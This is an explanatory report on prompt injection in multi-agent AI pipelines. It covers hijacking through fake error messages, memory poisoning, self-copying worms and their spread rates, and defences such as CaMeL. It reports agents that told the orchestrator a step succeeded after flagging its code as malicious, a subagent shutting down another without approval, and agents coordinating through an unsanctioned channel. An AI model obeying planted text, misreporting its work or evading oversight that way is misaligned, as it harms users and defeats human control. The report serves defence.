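This assumes that the planner and the payment agent are as wary of a colleague's message as the reader is of a stranger's document. If they instead accept 60% of the fraudulent requests that a colleague sends them, the share becomes

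0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018,

or 1.8%, about one in 56. That is 144 times as many, because each of the two later agents now fails 12 times as often. A test that handed every agent a raw invoice would still find a 5% failure rate for each and miss the problem.

The failures may also have a common cause. Developers often run all the agents in a pipeline on one model, with different system prompts, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the next. The general formula for agents A, B and C is

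P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed).

The chance that all three copies miss a fraudulent invoice is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, only if their failures are independent. Suppose one fraudulent invoice in ten uses a trick that fools any copy half the time, and the copies always stop the other nine. Each copy still has a failure rate of 5%, but all three fail on 0.1 × 0.5³ = 1.25% of invoices, 100 times the rate for independent failures. If instead one invoice in 20 uses a trick that always works, and the copies stop the rest, 5% get through and the two extra checks don't lower the failure rate.

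Models from different developers don't fail independently either. In the public competition, attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too, but attacks that worked on weaker models rarely worked on Opus. A stronger model may therefore be a good check on a weaker one, while a weaker model adds less protection to a stronger one. Every model in those tests read the same text, but a planner sees only a summary, which may leave out the attack or the evidence of it.

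### Hijacking the order of work

The invoice follows a fixed route, but in many multi-agent systems an orchestrator chooses the next agent after each step, based on the other agents' reports of results and errors. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed that an outsider can use these reports to steer a system, an attack they call control-flow hijacking.

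In the main experiment, a user asks the system to look at a web page. The page leads the system to download a file containing a fake error message, which says the file must be run before it can be read. The agent that opens the file reports this message as the result of its task. The orchestrator, which is built to work around errors, then has another agent run the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The agent that opened the file has become a confused deputy, because the attacker's request now looks like that agent's own report.

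Triedman and colleagues tested five set-ups from three open-source frameworks. They made 60 attempts with each combination of set-up and model, varying the wording of the user's request and of the false error. The table shows the share of attempts in which the system ran the malicious code. The last column gives the rate for three older injection templates.

| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injections |
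|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not tested |
| AutoGen, fixed order of agents | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper reports averages for each set-up that range from 45% to 64%, but the AutoGen rates in the table average 67% to 77%. The paper seems to have swapped these averages with those for another version of the attack.

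The systems using GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user directly asked them to, but they ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts when given the false error. Compared with those results, the near-zero rates in the last column mainly show that a plausible lie about an error worked better than three stock phrases. They do not show that pipelines resist prompt injection in general. Triedman and colleagues treat control-flow hijacking as a separate kind of attack, but it also relies on text planted by an outsider.

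A single agent's refusal did not always protect the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the agent that reads files then wrote malicious code itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the coding agent to run the code.

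These models date from 2024, and newer ones resist injections much better, so the rates are probably too high for current systems. But the attack exploits a system's tendency to look for another way when a step fails, which is behavior users want.

### Do agents trust their colleagues too much?

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration of injections that copy themselves from one agent to another. According to Triedman and colleagues, these injections led systems using GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Later work has compared how models respond to the same request when it comes from a person, a document or another agent.

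In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware by three routes. The attack worked on 17 models when a user typed the request, on 15 when the researchers hid it in a document that the agent retrieved, and on all 18 when one agent retrieved the document and asked another agent, which had access to a terminal, to run the command.

The 100% figure is the share of models classed as vulnerable. Each model faced six versions of the request, up to three times each, and one success was enough to class it as vulnerable. Only three models had resisted either of the other routes. Llama 4 resisted both, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document. The finding that models obey another agent after refusing a request that arrives by a different route therefore rests on these three. A comparison of single prompts also supports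 this finding, since the most effective version compromised every model through another agent but only 78% through a document.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents too readily. Another possible explanation is that the second agent's job was to carry out the instructions it received, and it saw only the bare command. It did not see the hidden text's obvious pressure to act at once and skip confirmation, which might have warned a model that something was wrong. The first agent had no terminal, so it only had to pass the command on.

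*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a pipeline of six agents for analysing financial documents against 14 kinds of attack, with 50 injections for each. Injections succeeded less often in messages between agents (31%) than in documents and other tool outputs (43%). Each figure is the highest rate among the three older models tested. An agent that accepts 60% of a colleague's bad requests, as in the invoice example, is therefore possible but not necessarily typical.

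Trust can also make agents reveal too much. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied only the level of trust between agents and found that higher trust led them to disclose more information than the task required. The danger was greatest when the collaboration looked ordinary, and openly malicious requests were easier to contain.

### What a subagent inherits

Some agents create subagents while they work. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) used OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, as its main test system. A new OpenClaw subagent could start with its parent's whole chat history and nearly all of the parent's tools, including the shell.

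Cai and colleagues gave the main agent a harmless rule to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they sent the subagent the word "popcorn", it read out the file too, although nobody had told it about the rule. A malicious rule could spread in the same way. In the invoice case, if the planner created a subagent to draft a monthly report, the subagent might inherit the fraudster's claim along with tools it did not need.

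Cleaning up the parent agent's context does not fix a subagent that already exists, because the subagent keeps its own copy. It can go on following a rule that someone has since deleted from the parent, and it doesn't receive corrections made there.

Checks can go out of date in a similar way. In another demonstration, the main agent read a shared file, found the word "SAFE" and recorded that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the word to "COMPROMISED". The main agent's record still listed the file as verified, so any later agent that relied on it would have missed the change.

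A compromised subagent could also shut down other subagents that might detect it. Cai and colleagues asked one subagent to shut down another that was tracking the price of Bitcoin, and the first did so without asking their parent agent. If the second subagent had been monitoring security, the pipeline would have lost that protection.

All these attacks also worked with models from five other developers, which suggests that the weaknesses lie in the framework and not in one model. But Cai and colleagues controlled the demonstrations and give no success rates, so although the results show that attacks through inheritance are possible, they don't establish how often an outsider would succeed.

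### Attacks whose parts look harmless

An attacker can also divide an attack so that no single agent or message looks suspicious. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies a pipeline in which one agent splits a user's request and sends the parts to specialised agents, some of which other companies might run. For example, a travel request could go to separate agents for flights, hotels and a rewards account.

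The attacker tampers with the prompt template of one specialised agent, meaning the text that its software combines with each request. The attacker also puts a keyword in the user's request. Each piece should look harmless and do nothing alone. The attack activates only if the part of the request containing the keyword reaches the tampered agent. Arif and colleagues estimate the chance of success as

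P(success) = P(keyword reaches the tampered agent) × P(template then works).

If these chances were 80% and 90%, for example, the attack would succeed 72% of the time.

The researchers simulated the routing by giving the tampered agent some chance of receiving any request about an account, plus an extra chance if the request contained the keyword. The table shows the results for OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5 mini.

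| Extra chance of reaching the tampered agent | Keyword alone | Template alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 3% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 3% | 73% |

The parts were less harmless on smaller models. With Mistral 7B, in one arrangement of agents, the template alone activated half the time.

Models trained to detect unsafe prompts and outputs caught some of the simpler attacks, but did much worse once the researchers optimised the routing and the placement of the keyword and template. Giving each agent only the text it needed reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to just 58%, because the tampered agent still received the part with the keyword. Restricting agents to a list of approved tools reduced it to 62%. That result is weak evidence of how much harm such restrictions prevent, because the test counted an attack as successful when a harmless marker appeared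 in the agent's output.

The attacker in this study is also unusually powerful because it controls both the user's request and one agent's template. In practice, an outsider might have to get the user to paste in the keyword. The simulation assumed the extra routing chance, and Arif and colleagues do not show that a keyword could influence a real router that strongly.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

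Every agent in the invoice pipeline could pass its own tests, which might confirm that the reader reports what an invoice says, that the planner writes suitable tasks for a given summary, and that the payment agent acts only on the planner's orders. The company also wants to be sure that no money goes to an account known only from an invoice, but none of these tests checks that. The reader is tested only on whether its summary matches the invoice, yet the planner treats that summary as true.

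In principle, engineers can close such a gap by ensuring that each component's output meets the assumptions built into the next. This is difficult with agents because they exchange ordinary language, and it is hard to list everything a model might infer from a message.

Even if every agent behaves well, someone who can alter the messages between them can change the outcome. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* describes such attacks, in which an intermediary might leave out a warning or reorder messages without compromising any agent.

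The number of possible routes also grows quickly. Suppose there are n agents and each can write to all the others. A message can go from the reader to the payment agent directly or through any number k of the other n − 2 agents, in any order. If it visits no agent twice, the number of routes is the sum of

(n − 2)! / (n − 2 − k)!

for all k from 0 to n − 2. With three agents there are 2 routes, with six there are 65, and with ten there are 109,601. Loops, shared files and tools add more. A developer can cut this number sharply by forbidding most of the links, and a fixed chain has only one route.

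But many systems choose their routes at run time, and the text they read can influence that choice, as the false error messages did. A system may also take steps that nobody requested. In one run by Triedman and colleagues, a system finished describing a harmless file, then explored the folder, found an attack file meant for another test and ran it. If agents can create subagents, testers don't know in advance which agents will exist.

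A single agent may also not see enough to recognise an attack. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes an experiment in which several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about one weekday. Each request looks reasonable, and no student's agent sees the other conversations, but someone who combines the answers can work out the professor's weekly calendar. The person using a pipeline may not see every step either. In an example from Cai and colleagues, one agent finds sources for a literature review, another filters them and a third writes the draft. The user can judge the draft but usually can't inspect every decision behind it.

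METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned channel to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the channel. The incident shows that a design diagram may omit channels that agents can use, although it was not a prompt injection.

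### When several agents are safer than one

The furniture maker could instead use one agent to read invoices, update records and pay suppliers. No information about sources would get lost between agents, but an agent that can send money would read every stranger's invoice, and one mistake would be enough to pay a fraudster. In the pipeline, the agent that reads invoices can't pay anyone, and the payment agent never reads the fraudster's own words. Even when the later agents trust the first one too much, the pipeline in this invented example lets through 1.8% of fraudulent invoices, compared with 5% for a single agent that fails as often as the one that reads invoices.

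In tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, dividing the work between two agents helped only when the second agent's tool was narrow enough. They replaced the terminal with a narrow tool for testing network connections and tried the attack on three models. A single agent with this tool still ran a malicious command that the attacker had attached to a network address. With two agents, the attack failed on all three models because the second agent took only the address it needed. But when the researchers used a file-search program that can also run other commands, the attack compromised the two-agent system with all three models.

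Paul and Nandy tested limits on which tools each agent could use in a larger pipeline. For example, the agent that retrieved documents could not run code, and the agent that ran code could not open the compliance databases. Software outside the models enforced these limits, and no agent in the tests managed to use a tool outside its role. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with safety instructions alone, with these limits added, and with all four defences they tested, which include signed messages and checks at the boundaries between agents.

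| Where the attack enters | Safety instructions only | Tools limited by role | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and other tool outputs | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 16% | 3.4% |

Limiting the tools did nothing against injections in messages between agents, which is unsurprising because an agent can do harm without leaving its role. The payment agent in the invoice example, for instance, is supposed to send money. Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the rates in the table imply about 3.2%. They used a fixed set of injections, so attackers who adapted to the defences might do better.

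Giving subagents less of their parent's context also helps. Cai and colleagues examined two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, which start each subagent with a prompt written for its role instead of a full copy of the parent's context. A malicious passage therefore reaches the subagent only if the parent passes it on. They found both frameworks harder to exploit than OpenClaw, but attributed this mostly to missing features rather than deliberate security design, so later versions could lose the advantage.

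Additional agents can also create more chances to stop an attack. In another experiment from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, a student tried to get an acquaintance's agent to invite someone to a gathering without revealing who was behind the invitation. This worked in some runs, but less often than other attacks, because the student's agent often refused to send the request or the acquaintance's agent failed to invite the target.

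A cross-check is most useful when it relies on something the attacker could not have changed. Another agent that reads the same summary of the invoice may repeat the planner's mistake. If the payment agent compares the account with a copy of the supplier's record made before the invoice arrived, it will notice the change. An employee can then call the supplier on a number already on file.

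## How can one injection persist and spread?

An injection can outlast the session in which an agent read it, because agents save text and read it again later. If the injection also makes the agent copy it into messages or files, it can spread to other agents without further work by the attacker. Researchers have built such self-copying text in controlled experiments, where it survived restarts and passed along chains of agents. In one experiment, preventing agents from changing their own start-up files stopped the attack completely.

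### Where injected text survives

A model's context window starts each session empty, so an agent needs external storage to remember anything from earlier sessions. In the invoice fraud, the reader might save a note that the timber supplier has changed banks, along with the fraudster's account number. A month later, the software adds that note to the prompt of a new session, and the account number is back in the context window even though nobody has reopened the invoice.

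| Where the text is | How it returns | What a clean-up has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The software searches the store for entries related to a new request | The entry, and later entries based on it |
| Start-up files with the agent's standing instructions | The software loads them at every start | The files, before the agent next starts |
| Shared documents and retrieval stores | Another agent opens or retrieves the document | Every copy, and documents made from it |
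| Installed skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code | The agent follows the skill when it uses it | The skill, and anything it changed during set-up |
| Logs and outputs used for training | The next model learns from them | The training data, and any model already trained on it |

Start-up files give planted text the most authority. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an agent that loads these files into its system prompt at every session without checking who wrote them. The agent can also edit the files, so if it copies a stranger's message into one, that message will look like an instruction from the agent's owner in later sessions.

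Documents can carry an injection to people who never exchange a message with the attacker. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes Håkon Måløy's demonstration against Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. When someone asked Copilot to write a new document using one that contained hidden instructions, Copilot copied the instructions into the new document, which could then spread them in the same way. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, but two attempted fixes failed, and Måløy published after 144 days with no fix in place. The attack spreads only as fast as people reuse the affected documents with Copilot.

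### How often poisoned memory works

Memory poisoning has to pass three stages, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures separately. The agent has to save the planted information, retrieve it for a later request, and act on it:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, given saved) × P(acted on, given retrieved).

A high success rate at one stage of an attack can therefore be misleading. In one setting of *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the strongest attack got false memories into GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 almost every time. The memory system then retrieved them for 90% to 95% of later requests close to the attacker's goal, but for only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones.

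Published success rates vary with the agent and the test. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 50% across six classes of attack on two agents, with higher rates for agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively. *MemPoison* (2026) reports rates of up to 95% against systems that save only selected information. Some of the highest figures may not carry over to real use. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an earlier attack with a reported success rate of over 95% at planting memories had been tested largely in idealised conditions.

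*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems on the same tasks. One tool result in the first session contained an injection, and the agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, then continued with ordinary work in areas such as banking and travel. In some runs, another model had first improved the injection by testing versions of it in practice runs.

The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session. For the last column, the researchers mixed tasks from all the areas and filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations beforehand.

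| Memory system | What it stores | Basic injection | Improved injection | Memory already filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | A graph of things and their relations | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | Several levels, including a core that stays in view | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the episodes behind them | 39% | 67% | 45% |

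The systems differed mainly in what happened after they saved the injection. Four of them saved at least part of the basic injection in about 98% of runs, but A-MEM retrieved it for 90% of later tasks and Graphiti for only 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the whole injection, but its search returned a list of facts that didn't include it.

An injection could also fail at first and work later. With A-MEM and the improved injection, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of runs during the session where it read the text, and in 71% during a later session. In more than half the runs, a test that ended with the first session would therefore have recorded a failed attack that later succeeded.

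Poisoned memories also multiplied. An agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did, and that record repeats the instruction. When A-MEM retrieved poisoned memories from a basic injection, the results included these later copies about 40% of the time.

Filling the memory with harmless entries beforehand weakened the attack, because they competed with the poisoned ones for retrieval. But Memora was still vulnerable in 45% of runs. An attacker who knows what an agent will be asked can also write text that matches those requests.

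### From injection to training data

If a developer trains a model on an agent's logs, a prompt injection can become data poisoning. Suppose the furniture maker saves records of completed tasks and later fine-tunes a new model on them. The fraudulent payment looks like a success in these records, because the agents paid the invoice without an error. A model trained on enough such records might learn to treat a note in an invoice as a good reason to change an account number. The fraudster doesn't need access to the training data, because the company's own agents write the examples.

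Deleting the note from the agents' memory would no longer be enough, because the new model's parameters would contain the habit. Text that copied itself could make the model more likely to learn the habit, since it would leave traces in many agents' logs and a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor. This route remains a plausible inference, because neither of the teams that followed planted text, Zhang and colleagues through files and messages and Yang and colleagues through memory, trained a new model on the results.

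A developer could record the source of everything an agent read and leave out sessions that included untrusted content, but for an agent that answers email, that might be nearly every session.

### Text that copies itself

Cohen and colleagues built an early example, Morris II, in 2024. They named it after a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, that spread across the internet in 1988. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes Morris II as a prompt inside an email. An assistant that retrieved the email while doing its work leaked data and forwarded the prompt to other people, whose assistants could do the same. These were simplified test assistants, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the spread ended once an assistant stopped retrieving the email. Later experiments have used newer models and text that stays in an agent's files.

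OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found self-copying injections in June 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied them into emails, files and code comments while carrying out a harmful task, such as deleting a folder. The published examples show a single agent reproducing the text, which a worm requires, but they don't show the injection spreading from one agent to another. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals in order to train future models to resist such injections.

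In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would pass on ideas and goals by persuading one another. In one test, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a cause to promote. Text promoting AI dominance over people spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more easily. Causes spread much less when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary.

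In another test, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so the text could pass on only through files. *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, reports that four harmful instructions each survived 20 successive transfers, even though the researchers deleted everything except the agents' start-up file between transfers. One instruction was to delete files, and another was to run an unknown installation script. GPT-5.4, a capable model, had ignored the message about AI dominance in the coding project, but in the chain it was as vulnerable as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

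Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. They compromised the first agent themselves, then let it try up to three times to compromise a second agent, with up to eight exchanges per attempt. An attempt counted as a success only if the second agent saved the text in its start-up file, carried out the planted command after a restart, and later passed the text on. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Recommending a malicious skill worked best, at 82%.

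They also followed chains of up to five transfers. With a malicious skill, chains averaged 4.8 transfers, because every agent installed the same file. When agents had to repeat the instruction in their own words, the wording grew vaguer and the average fell to 3.0.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report that an injection spread through three agents on each of three unnamed frameworks, and also from one framework to another. Scheduled tasks triggered the copying, so nobody had to do anything after the first message. The paper gives few trial counts, so its results show that such spread is possible but not how often it would succeed.

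### When does an outbreak grow?

Let R be the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. Starting from one agent, the expected number of new cases at step n is R<sup>n</sup>. If R is 1.5, the expected number at step 10 is about 58. If R is 0.8, it is about 0.1, and the whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

In the simplest case,

R = k × p,

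where k is the number of agents that a compromised agent reaches and p is the chance of compromising each one. An outbreak tends to grow when k is greater than 1/p. At the 63% success rate of *AgentWorm*, that means reaching two or more agents. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per round, which gives an R of 3.15 for each round. They did not measure how many contacts real agents have.

A developer can lower k by limiting whom an agent may message and which files it shares. But agents may also be connected in ways the design doesn't include. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested software that runs coding agents in separate containers. They found that one container could read data from another over a default network, and that disconnecting the receiving container from the network stopped this.

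Warnings and more resistant models lower p. If 70% of the agents were immune, an R of 3.15 would fall to about 0.95. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in the system prompt stopped almost all spread. According to Xakep, they tried more than 150 revised texts to get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none compromised more than one agent in a chain.

Warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*, which tested different models and a different attack. The most specific warning reduced the success rate across four models from 65% to 37%, which still gives an R of 1.85 with five contacts. Zhang and colleagues found that the warning and the planted text often ended up in the same start-up file, where the models gave both equal authority and followed the more concrete one.

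Limits outside the model were more reliable, but only if they stopped the text from persisting. The table shows how often each stage of the attack succeeded with the same four models.

| Protection | Text saved in the start-up file | Planted command carried out | Text passed on later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Shell commands restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| All tools in a temporary sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

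An agent with restricted shell commands could do no harm through the shell but could still spread the injected text. The sandbox discarded all file changes at the end of each session, including changes to the start-up file. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues checked enabled the sandbox.

A sandbox may not stop an agent from reading text and forwarding it in the same session. When Zha and Wang disabled file writing on one framework, the text could still spread but did not persist. Disabling messaging instead prevented the text from spreading, but it still persisted.

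### Where the comparison with disease fails

The formula describes an average, but real outbreaks depend on chance. If each compromised agent compromises 1.5 others on average, and that number follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model of random counts), about 42% of outbreaks still die out.

The contacts are also not random. An orchestrator that writes to every other agent can spread text much faster than expected from the average. When many agents run on the same model, the outcomes are not independent either.

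Planted text can change as agents pass it on, and it can keep spreading even as it loses its original content. In one chain studied by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a message about AI rights lost its position on rights after several transfers, but agents kept passing on an invitation to join a "chain of minds". An attacker can also rewrite a text that has stopped working.

Defenders can do things that doctors can't, such as updating every hosted agent at once. If every agent gets the injected instructions from the same web page or skill, removing that source prevents new infections by that route. Defenders would still need to remove the instructions from agents that have already saved them.

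### Removing the text

Restarting an agent clears its context window but reloads its files, so text that an attacker has planted in them can survive. In each of 90 trials by Zhang and colleagues, the planted text was still in the start-up file after five restarts. Agents carried out the command in that text after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the text had reached them.

Deleting an injection works only if every copy is removed. If an owner deletes the original entry from A-MEM, later entries that repeat it may remain. A subagent may have its own copy of its parent's context, and another agent that is still compromised can send the text again.

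Zhang and colleagues modelled this with agents that could be compromised again after cleaning. Their equations imply that, early in an outbreak, the number of compromised agents changes in each round by a factor of

(1 + kp)(1 − c),

where c is the share of compromised agents that owners clean per round. With five contacts, a 63% success rate and half the agents cleaned, the factor is 4.15 × 0.5 ≈ 2.1, so the outbreak grows. With one contact it is about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. With five contacts, owners would have to clean more than 76% of compromised agents in every round to stop the growth.

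Rollback means restoring memory and files from a copy saved before the attack. It can remove entries that no search would flag as malicious, but the owner has to know when the attack began and will lose legitimate work saved since then. Yang and colleagues found the entries changed by the poisoned session by comparing memory before and after it, but an owner could do this only after identifying that session. In a pipeline, the owner would also have to roll back the other agents and shared files, or they could reintroduce the injected text. Rollback also cannot undo a payment or unsend an email.

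Zha and Wang propose software that labels any file containing outside text or anything an agent wrote after reading such text. Agents cannot load a labelled file while they can send messages or run commands. The software also locks the start-up files and accepts new memories only in fixed formats. After an agent reads outside text directly, it loses its risky powers until a separate check restores them.

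They prove that a worm spreading through files cannot complete its cycle if the software labels all such text and controls every read. In their tests on one framework, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued, but they count sending a message as a risky action, so under a strict reading an email assistant could not answer a stranger without a separate check. The labels might also help clean-up by showing which files to inspect.

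### Has this happened outside experiments?

These studies do not document a self-copying injection spreading among agents in ordinary use. Cross reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls, and Zhang and colleagues say they aim to identify such threats before they appear in real use. Måløy used a commercial product, but only in a demonstration.

The closest real events to a spreading injection involved OpenAI's own agents, which used an unsanctioned message board during the Hugging Face attack. No outsider's injection is known to have started this behaviour. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful plans can spread through such channels even if agents rarely invent them. In their tests, agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% when they had to continue harmful work that seemed already under way. The tests covered one handover, not a chain,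 and Wu and colleagues say it is unclear from the real incidents how the behaviour spread.

News reports also use "AI worm" for a different danger. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) covers a warning from Anthropic about small AI models that could copy themselves onto household devices. Such a worm would copy its own model onto each device, whereas a self-copying injection needs only text and an agent that follows it.

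## Which system designs limit the damage?

The most dependable designs use ordinary software to restrict what the model can do, on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes deceive it. The best-studied one, CaMeL, plans a task before any model reads outside text, and checks where each value came from before acting on it. In tests, it cut the success rate of injections to a few percent or less, but agents also completed fewer tasks. With such designs, false information can still do harm through permitted actions, and the protection is only as good as the rules people write.

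### From stopping attacks to limiting harm

Filters and training make prompt injections less likely to work, but David C advises developers to plan for the ones that still do. He says they should assume that anyone who can get text in front of a model can misuse every tool it can call, and concentrate on safeguards outside the model that restrict those tools, such as a cap on refunds. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right.

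*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that can read its owner's mailbox already has the first two, since anyone can email the owner. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. When researchers reported such attacks, companies usually blocked the agent's way of sending information out. Blocking every route can be hard, because even loading an image can send data to an attacker's server in the image's web address. Users can also bring all three features together by combining tools from several companies, and none of those companies can prevent it.

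Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant could follow the rule by reading only mail from trusted senders, or by working in a test environment with no private data. It could also follow the rule by sending mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft. An agent can change its configuration during a session if the change blocks the path of an attack. For instance, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties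 at once should not work without supervision.

Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that combining untrusted input with the power to change things is dangerous even without private data. For example, an agent that edits a public wiki could delete pages. Meta says its rule addresses only the worst consequences of injection, and that an agent that follows it may still give misleading answers.

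David C also recommends a simpler principle, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails you can't search your mailbox, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The principle also protects the wiki, because a stranger with no right to delete pages couldn't gain that right through the agent. But it rules out a lot of ordinary work, such as answering a customer's question from earlier correspondence, which requires both the customer's email and the owner's mailbox. One way around this is to have one model read the email and another search the mailbox.

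### A planning model and a quarantined model

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A planning model, which he calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the quarantined model's output and gives the planning model only a name for it, so the planning model can refer to the text without seeing it.

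Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The planning model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. It then asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the planning model only that the summary is ready.
4. The planning model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

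An instruction hidden in the email could corrupt the summary, but it could not reach the planning model, which has the tools. The planning model may receive the quarantined model's output only when software can verify that the output is harmless, for example when it must be one category from a fixed list.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text through to the planning model would undo the protection. Attackers can still trick users into pasting hostile text into their requests.

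In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues found a further weakness in the pattern, which stops an attacker from choosing the system's actions but not from tampering with the values used in them. Their system, CaMeL, addresses this weakness.

### One email task in CaMeL

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from the CaMeL paper in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. An attacker could add an instruction to the notes to give the attacker's address as Bob's.

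1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. It fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes. The program accepts only an email address as its answer, so it cannot return a paragraph of new instructions. But the attacker's address is a valid email address, and the deceived model returns it.
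4. The interpreter labels the address and the document's name as untrusted too, because both came from the notes. Labels can also record who may read a piece of data.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy, which in this case allows email only to addresses the user trusts. The attacker's address isn't one of them, so the interpreter asks the user to approve the message.

The earlier dual-model pattern would have sent the document to the attacker, because it has no equivalent of the last two steps.

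CaMeL therefore combines two protections. The planning model writes the program before any model reads the notes, so text in the notes cannot add a step, such as forwarding the whole mailbox. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. The second protection, the policy, controls what each planned step may do with the data. Without a policy, the attacker would get the document even though the program ran as written.

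A policy can also check the wrong thing. If the attacker had changed the document's name instead of the address, Bob would have received a different file, perhaps a confidential one. The trusted-recipient policy would have allowed this because Bob is trusted. To prevent it, the policy would also have to check whether Bob is allowed to read that file.

### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

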